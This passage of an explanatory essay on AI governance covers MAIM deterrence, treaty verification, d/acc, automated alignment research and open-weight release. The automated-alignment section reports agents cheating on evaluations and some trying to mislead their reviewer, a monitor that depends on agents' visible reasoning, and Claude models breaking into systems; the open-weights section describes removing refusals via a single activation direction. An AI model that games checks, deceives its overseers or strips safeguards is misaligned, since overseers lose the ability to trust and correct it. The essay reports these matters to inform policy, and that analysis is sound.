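Another design requires no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, which should deter it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in this position because large data centres are easy to damage.

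The sabotage would escalate in stages. A rival might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly use malware to attack the data centre's chips or power supply, and later bomb the data centre. To keep the threat stable, states would make these stages known in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people. Under the strategy, states would also keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and strengthen their own AI industries.

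Whether the threat deters anyone depends on whether carrying it out would make sense. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would bring it dominance, *w* the chance that sabotage would stop the project, *L* the loss from being dominated and *S* the cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

w × p × L > S

If *p* is 10% and a cyberattack has a 30% chance of working, the attack makes sense only if the attacker expects to lose less than 3% of *L* by carrying it out. A missile strike might have an 80% chance of working, which would justify losses of up to 8% of *L*. But a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war that does as much damage as *L*. A country may therefore be unable to credibly threaten any attack that is likely to stop the project.

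In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned, among other things, whether a state would know when a rival's AI progress justified an attack. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder to judge, because the whole process might take only a few months. Sabotage is also more likely to destroy machines than knowledge, and a developer with backup copies of its model's weights could restart elsewhere.

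| | Treaty draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above set limits, and some research | A bid for dominance, which rivals define for themselves |
| Who watches | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Mainly intelligence agencies |
| What happens after a breach | Sanctions, then possibly force | Sabotage, then possibly force |
| Main advantage | Openness lets a country prove that it has complied | It needs no signatures |
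| Main weakness | Governments have to accept intrusive limits | States may attack too early, too late or by mistake |

The treaty and MAIM both ultimately rely on force, and both fail if nobody detects the dangerous project, but they create different incentives. A country that opens its data centres is safer under the treaty, whereas under MAIM it also gives rivals a list of targets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do support more transparency, which would work best if inspections came with a promise not to attack a site that passed.

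### How to check a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips.

Each country would first declare its chips and the sites that house them. Inspectors could compare these lists with sales records and the output of the few factories that make advanced chips. Even if the records accounted for 99% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 could complete a forbidden training run in about three days. American officials would also have less independent information about chips that Huawei makes in China than about those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

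Next, inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and fit seals and cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. They could also check power use. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site that declared 20,000 should use no more than about 28 megawatts. If it used 42 megawatts, inspectors could ask whether it housed another 10,000. Satellites can help find large undeclared sites, but a thousand chips draw only 1.4 megawatts, which could be hidden in an ordinary factory.

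Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips had been doing, which is much harder. One approach is for each chip to keep a tamper-proof record of its work, so that inspectors can check a random sample. If a forbidden run used a share *f* of the chips, and they checked *s* of them, the chance of missing the run would be

(1 − f)ˢ

If a run uses 10,000 of a million chips, *f* is 1%, and checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching the run. For a run on only 1,000 chips, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks. Both numbers are manageable, but they assume that every chip is on the list and that nobody can forge the records.

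To test the records, inspectors could ask a developer to save digital fingerprints of its data and of the model's weights at regular intervals. They would then repeat some stretches of the training run on a trusted computer and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding a fake. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors need to tell harmless noise from cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) showed that this is possible when a model generates text. Its method could detect a compressed version of the declared model from about 300 tokens of output.

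Training is more difficult to check, partly because the attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning look much like answers to customers.

Finally, inspectors would have to do all this without learning trade or military secrets. They could repeat the calculations in a sealed data centre that both countries had helped to build, and take away only the answer "consistent" or "inconsistent". From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem, developing equipment that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing a warhead's design. The equipment worked fairly well, but the governments never put it into regular use. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, since even their size and location may be secret.

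Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). But the first three work only on chips that inspectors know about, so at a secret site only the last three would remain, and the chance of missing the violation would rise to 12.5%.

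| Step | Possible now, given access | Still needs development | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Lists, sales records, serial numbers | A reliable count of past production | Months for large sites |
| Confirm the declarations | Visits, seals, satellite images, power readings | Finding small secret sites | Months for large sites; no reliable method for small ones |
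| Check the workloads | Company logs, interviews, some repeated calculations | Tamper-proof devices, and methods for training | One to three years for attached devices |
| Protect secrets | Supervised visits, limited reports | Sealed computers that both sides trust | Two to five years |

No one has tested a complete system, so the times are rough guesses based on how long comparable hardware takes to build. Baker and colleagues say that states could not be confident until research on the technical problems makes "significant progress".

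Building checks into new chips would probably take two or three years, the usual time to design and manufacture a new generation. The new chips could then spread quickly, since chips less than two years old would make up 91% of the world's stock if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year. But if countries froze chip production, the old chips would stay in use, so they would need checking devices that could be attached to existing machines.

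### Past attempts at restraint

Countries and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US government turned those rules into guidelines in 1976. Researchers appear to have respected the pause, but it was short and few laboratories could do the work. Governments funded most of the research, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, didn't yet exist.

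**Nuclear tests.** The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, partly because the United States had asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered only three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but not the development of weapons. Countries have carried out about three quarters of all nuclear tests underground. A cap on large training runs could likewise push developers towards methods that are harder to detect.

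A full ban on nuclear testing followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the first quarter of this century.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union was a member but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

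Tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet program, which is a warning against relying too much on whistleblowers. If each employee had a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 employees would have a 92% chance of being exposed that year (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). The Soviet case suggests that the chance per person is far lower in a police state. AI that can do research also reduces the number of people who need to know about a project. With 50 employees, the chance of exposure would fall to 22%, even at the same 0.5% rate.

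**Human cloning.** After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning to produce a child. Governments couldn't agree on a worldwide treaty because they were divided over cloning embryos for research, so the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Still, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The procedure is unsafe, and few people would gain from it. Disapproval doesn't restrain everyone, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui secretly created gene-edited babies.

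| Technology | Can outsiders see a breach? | Military value | Commercial value | How many could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Poorly, though scientists published openly | Uncertain | Low at first | A few laboratories, soon many |
| Nuclear tests | Very well in the atmosphere, less well underground | Very high | Almost none | A handful of states |
| Biological weapons | Poorly | High, but hard to use | Almost none for weapons | Dozens of states |
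| Human cloning | Poorly until a birth or an announcement | Almost none | Low | Many laboratories |
| Frontier AI | Large sites well, their work poorly | Very high | Very high | A few companies now, many later |

The conditions for an agreement on AI are less favourable than in any of these cases, because AI offers both large profits and military advantage. Nuclear testing did not make anyone billions, and cloning had no military use. However, frontier training still requires large sites and chips from a few factories, so limits on very large training runs are closer to the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which largely worked. Limits on research into better methods are closer to the ban on biological weapons, because the same research has peaceful uses and can be done in a small building.

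Countries can take years to agree on how to check a treaty. In another nuclear treaty, signed in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it didn't enter into force until 1990, after they had added stronger verification. To prepare for this, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in 1988. Before agreeing to any limits, the United States and China could try a similar experiment with one data centre each, to find out whether inspectors can identify a large training run.

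## Steering research towards safety and defence

Agreements between countries would take years to negotiate and test. Funders and companies can act sooner, by influencing the order in which new technologies arrive. If protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones, the world may be safer even if total progress stays the same.

### Protection before danger

Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because someone would evade any ban. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and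 sensors while delaying weapons.

Suppose 100 researchers work on two projects. One needs 225 researcher-years and will produce a model so good at programming that it can break into almost any computer. The other needs 150 and will produce a tool that repairs software automatically. The researchers who finish first join the other project. Installing the repair tool everywhere takes one more year.

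| Researchers on the model / the tool | Model ready | Tool ready | Tool installed | Time exposed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 25 | 3 years | 3.75 years | 4.75 years | 21 months | 17% |
| 50 / 50 | 3.75 years | 3 years | 4 years | 3 months | 3% |

The figures in the last column are based on an assumed 10% chance per year of a disastrous attack while the model exists and the tool isn't fully installed. Both plans complete the same work in three years and nine months, but the second removes more than four fifths of the risk. Under the second plan, people wait nine months longer for the model's useful abilities.

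AI research rarely divides neatly into defence and offence. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so one model can serve defenders and attackers. A developer can still give defenders a head start. Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It also reports that a group on the chat platform Discord gained access to the model on the first day, which would have given some outsiders the same head start.

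People who accept differential development can still disagree about whether AI should come early or late. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger would conclude from the same principle that it should come last.

### Defensive acceleration

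Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme he called d/acc in late 2023. The "d" stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential", according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Buterin was responding both to people who want to accelerate all technology and to people who want a few cautious institutions to control AI. He complained that too many plans on both sides involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

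In *The d/acc Vision*, Buterin (2024) favours fields that include computer security, biological defence, physical resilience and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out what is true. He prefers defences that people can use without trusting a central authority, such as better air filters, which a school can install without anyone's permission and which work against both natural and engineered viruses. This preference is his main difference from Bostrom, who counted surveillance among the technologies worth promoting.

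*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that small groups can often use a technology that only large ones can make. A village can run on solar panels it can't manufacture, for example. AI has the same problem because almost all advanced chips come from a few factories. A decentralised defence that runs on AI would still depend on those suppliers.

By January 2025, Buterin thought superintelligence might be only five years away and that accelerating good technologies would not be enough, Bitcoinist reports. According to Coinlive, he also proposed two ways to slow AI development. The first is legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. The second is a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. The soft pause is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central power, because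 somebody has to decide when to use it.

### Tools instead of agents

Developers could also build AI that is useful without being both general and autonomous. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well and does nothing else. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

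Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", the main project at LawZero, would have general capabilities but would not take actions. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, such as "this action will cause serious harm". Developers could use it to block another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

Commercial incentives favour agents because they save customers the time of approving each step. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to approve each one, approval alone takes almost seven hours. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents also have a technical advantage, because a system that chooses its own experiments and calculations can learn more efficiently than one that waits for instructions. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent, since a short program can carry out each of its suggestions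 and then ask for the next.

AI companies also have reason to prefer agents because they want AI to do the companies' own research. Tools may still be the better choice in fields such as drug design, where one very accurate prediction is worth a lot. But tools are unlikely to replace general agents unless the law makes agents more expensive. Aguirre proposes doing this through strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

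### Who can steer, and how to tell whether it worked

| Instrument | Who decides | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Governments, charities and investors | Developers adopt defences that would not otherwise exist |
| Reserved compute | The company that owns the chips, or legislators | Usage records show that safety teams got the promised share |
| Staff transfers | Company management | New safety results, and slower work on capabilities |
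| Procurement | Governments and other large customers | Suppliers improve the products they sell to everyone |
| Liability | Legislatures and courts | Companies fix dangers before an accident happens |
| Shared public laboratory | The governments that pay for it | Outsiders confirm or refute companies' safety claims |

**Research funding** can start small. According to 80,000 Hours, the investor Entrepreneurs First ran a defensive acceleration programme that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. Prizes make success easier to measure. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at a cost of about $152 per task.

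Companies' promises to reserve computing power for safety research need outside checks. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. *Fortune* later reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. An outside evaluator embedded in the company, with access to usage records, could have found the shortfall within months.

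**Staff transfers** are the method Anthropic has used most visibly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first few dozen people came mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and the running of finished models, and that the next hundred or more include some of the company's senior technical leaders. Outsiders can count the transfers but can't tell from the count whether capability research slowed, because new hires or AI could fill the gaps.

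**Procurement** lets a buyer promise to pay for a defence before anyone has built it. In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised to spend $1.5 billion on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met their standards. A government could make a similar promise for software that repairs hospital networks. A government's purchases would have less influence over general AI models, because most of the revenue from those models comes from private customers.

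**Liability** deters companies only if they expect to be around to pay. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a small accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one. Under this rule, an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July could have led to a large penalty even though it did little direct damage. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but doesn't think it can make AI safe on its own.

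**A shared public laboratory**, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, could either give academics enough chips to study models at frontier scale or have a monopoly on building the most advanced AI. A monopoly would remove the race between companies but concentrate enormous power in one institution. A laboratory for academics would be much easier to start, although it could become another competitor if its managers measured success by the power of its models.

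### Automating alignment research

Money and staff may matter less if AI can do the safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models could give alignment the same boost they already gave to capabilities. In the accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

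In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, with ten known faults including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents shared their results and built on one another's code.

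Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. On each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero, rather than the 53% that an ordinary average would give. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents also couldn't train on benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

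Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

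The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

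In another test, closer to how companies might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equivalent to about 36% more effective compute by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable one.

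Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. The monitor that looked for cheating used the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so openly.

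### Whether alignment can keep up

The same models can speed up both alignment and capability research, but probably not equally. Suppose half of alignment work has quick, reliable tests and AI makes that half ten times as fast, while the other half stays at human speed. Alignment research overall would then be only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.05 + 0.5)). Capability research has slow parts too, but researchers usually notice when a capability method fails because the model does worse at its task. When an alignment method fails by teaching a model to hide a fault, the model may look better.

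Chen and colleagues' agents needed people to choose the faults and validate the benchmarks. This dependence is serious because METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly once the important faults appear only in work that lasts for days. If each attempt took a week instead of half an hour, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that models can finish would grow almost fourfold in that time. More agents and chips would shorten the wait, which is a good argument for reserving compute.

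*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that could happen even if no AI agent sabotaged the research. Alignment includes vague tasks that people supervise badly, such as judging whether many separate results together show that a system is safe. If people and agents miss the same errors, the developer will deploy a misaligned model believing it is safe.

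Measuring a fault doesn't guarantee a fix either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins by Claude models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in reports on earlier models. Automated research will therefore probably help most with faults that people can already measure, and may help with the rest only if capability research slows down. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety work, which gives alignment research a small head start.

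### When safety research makes AI more capable

The system that Chen and colleagues built could also advance research on AI capabilities. Anthropic has published the code, and someone could replace its safety benchmarks with programming tests. Critics of safety research have long made a similar complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a reward, r, that predicts their choices:

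probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is one point higher, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to earn high rewards. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, including Amodei, developed the method for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach goals that people can recognise but not write down. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

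RLHF also made language models much better products. Ouyang and colleagues found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success drew huge investment into AI.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found this method or a substitute, and that holding it back would have created an overhang of unnoticed abilities. He also saw it as a necessary step towards better alignment methods. His points are reasonable, but nobody can rerun history without RLHF to check them. The safety gains were real but incomplete. Models trained this way learn what people approve of, which encourages sycophancy,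 one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues' agents later had to fix.

Such research helps if it speeds up alignment work more than it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI is 48 months away and the necessary alignment work will take 60 months, a gap of 12 months. A project that saves six months of alignment work but brings dangerous AI two months closer cuts the gap to eight months. If it instead saves two months and brings dangerous AI six months closer, the gap grows to 16. This is a real possibility for work that makes models more useful, as RLHF shows. Protecting model weights from theft or investigating incidents carries much less of this risk.

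### Making society harder to damage

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the protection outside the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish advertising from an attempt to steal passwords. Email filters, web browsers and banks have more of that context, and they work whichever model wrote the message. A company that makes DNA to order can also refuse dangerous sequences, wherever the customer got them. Restrictions on who may develop AI, by contrast, leave society with less practice at defending itself. Some people favour open release as a means of defence for the same reason.

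This kind of protection works only if defenders have time to react. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. A worm that doubled its reach every hour would spread from one computer to a million in 20 hours. Amodei's hypothetical botnet would be even harder to remove, because AI agents could adapt to each countermeasure.

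Other harms leave no chance to recover and learn from them. Bostrom based much of his 2002 argument on the point that trial and error fails when people might not survive the first error. Nobody can take back model weights once they are stolen, either.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers still need computers, money and laboratories, so defenders have many places to stop them before a disaster becomes irreversible. That answer is fairly strong for fraud and bioweapons, where the obstacles are known, but weaker for a system that can look for new routes faster than people can close them. Filters, backups and DNA screening are worth funding under any forecast, but they are little reason to drop limits on the systems most likely to get past them.

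## Giving more people access to AI

Another response to the dangers of AI is to spread it as widely as possible. If only one company or government had the strongest AI, it could dominate everyone else, so some people prefer many owners who can restrain one another. Supporters often call this "democratising" AI, but they use the word for very different policies, some of which would make a slowdown much harder.

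### Four meanings of "democratising"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how AI companies use the word and found four meanings.

| Meaning | What people get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | A product they can afford and operate | A free chatbot |
| Wider development | The means to build or change a model | BLOOM, a model for 46 languages that over 1,000 volunteers built in a year |
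| Shared profits | Part of the money AI earns | A tax on AI companies that pays for a basic income |
| Shared control | A say in what developers build and who may use it | A citizens' assembly that sets a company's release policy |

A model can be open to everyone while its makers alone decide its design. In 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could download, modify and run on a home computer. A designer in Hanoi could use it for free and retrain it on Vietnamese art, but she had no say in which pictures it was trained on, whether the artists got paid, or whether Stability AI should publish it at all. Stability AI was itself unelected, though Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology.

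The meanings can also conflict, because the public might vote to restrict access. Software that designs medicines is one example. In 2022 researchers changed one such program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, though someone would still have had to make them. Few people need this software, so Seger and colleagues suggest that a small, controlled group could use it and everyone could have the medicines. They conclude that shared control matters most, since wider access is good only if the people it affects want it.

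### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop AI from having one dominant owner. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and he said the technology should belong to the world.

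In December 2015, OpenAI announced that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both give this wording, but the copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" (OpenAI, 2015).

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which Musk and Altman explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

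Giving more people access to AI works only if AIs improve gradually and do what their owners want, and Alexander doubted both. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. If Dr. Good publishes her designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and launch while she is still testing, so the least careful person determines how soon an AI is launched. Alexander worried much less about a company gaining too much power, because a government could break it up. That safeguard offers little protection if the government itself has the AI.

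Within weeks, OpenAI's founders accepted part of this argument. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. Musk replied "Yup", The Independent reports.

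OpenAI became less open between 2019 and 2023. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 without publishing its weights, and didn't disclose GPT-4's size in 2023. In 2025 it published weights again, for two smaller models called gpt-oss.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). OpenAI replied that hundreds of millions of people used its free version. These claims could both be true, since one is about closed development and the other about wide use, but neither is about shared control. OpenAI says it had refused to let Musk run the company because no individual should have absolute control over it, but the refusal still left the decisions to a small group.

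### How openness affects a race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined the idea soon after OpenAI's founding. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He expected mostly benefits in the short term, since software costs almost nothing to copy. Outsiders could also improve safety. A developer who overestimates an AI's safety may not find out until much later, whereas one who overestimates its abilities soon sees it fail at its tasks.

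The main drawback of wider access comes near the end of a race to build human-level AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in their chips and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose safety measures take six months to build and test after the AI works. A developer with a one-year lead can wait for them and stay ahead, but a developer with a one-month lead would have to let a rival overtake it. The developer with the shorter lead would also struggle to accept any safety measure that made its AI slower.

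Openness also increases the number of teams near the frontier, which raises the chance that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each team has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the overall chance is 23% with five teams and 64% with 20.

Bostrom doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who share code may build AIs with the same hidden flaw, and those AIs could all fail together. If AI needed only one more insight, openness could even help a small group take control, because that group could add the insight to everyone else's work.

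In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader can keep a safety level of up to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the teams' enmity. Sharing code lowers this limit by reducing the lead, while sharing profits raises it by reducing enmity, since the losers also gain. For illustration, the next table assumes that each policy halves the quantity it reduces.

| Policy | Lead, Δ | Enmity, e | Safety level, Δ/e | Chance of disaster |
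|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Share code | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Share profits | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Share both | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

Bostrom considered a compromise in which a project starts open and becomes secretive later, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the later harms. But he thought this would do little to reduce hostility between rivals, because they have little reason to trust a promise of openness that a company can withdraw. OpenAI's history supports him, since it promised openness when it was founded and later became more secretive.

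### What happens when a company publishes the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for misuse, ban customers, fix faults or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and can be downloaded in just over an hour on a fast connection. It would fit on eight H100 chips, which cost about $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip.

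Releasing weights only to trusted people often fails. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights leaked a week later. Seger and colleagues also mention Google researchers who withheld the code for an image-generation technique because they feared misuse, only for someone else to reproduce it in 11 days.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing it stopped most refusals with little harm to the models' other abilities. Tom's Hardware reports in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* that anyone can download a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with its safeguards removed.

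It is harder to add knowledge that a model never had. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though they could use dangerous information in the prompt. This method would probably work less well for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

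Open weights limit how much time a cautious company can gain by delaying a model's release. If developers who publish their weights match a dangerous model after six months, defenders have only six months to prepare, even if the company waits a year. Developers who are behind can also build on a published model without paying for its pretraining, so they catch up faster while the leaders wait. A slowdown is therefore unlikely to last much longer than the leaders' head start if other developers can keep publishing stronger weights.

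### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That December, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the 2026 models. In September 2026, the strongest Chinese open-weight model was still well behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index.

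These comparisons leave out models that companies keep in-house, so open developers may be further behind than they appear. Developers can also tune models to do well on public benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary work.

Open models can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays constant. When the length of task that models could finish doubled every 196 days, a model with a six-month lead could finish tasks about twice as long. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about three times as long. Whatever its length, the lag doesn't show that open models are safe, because a model six months behind may already be able to do serious damage.

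### The arguments for open weights

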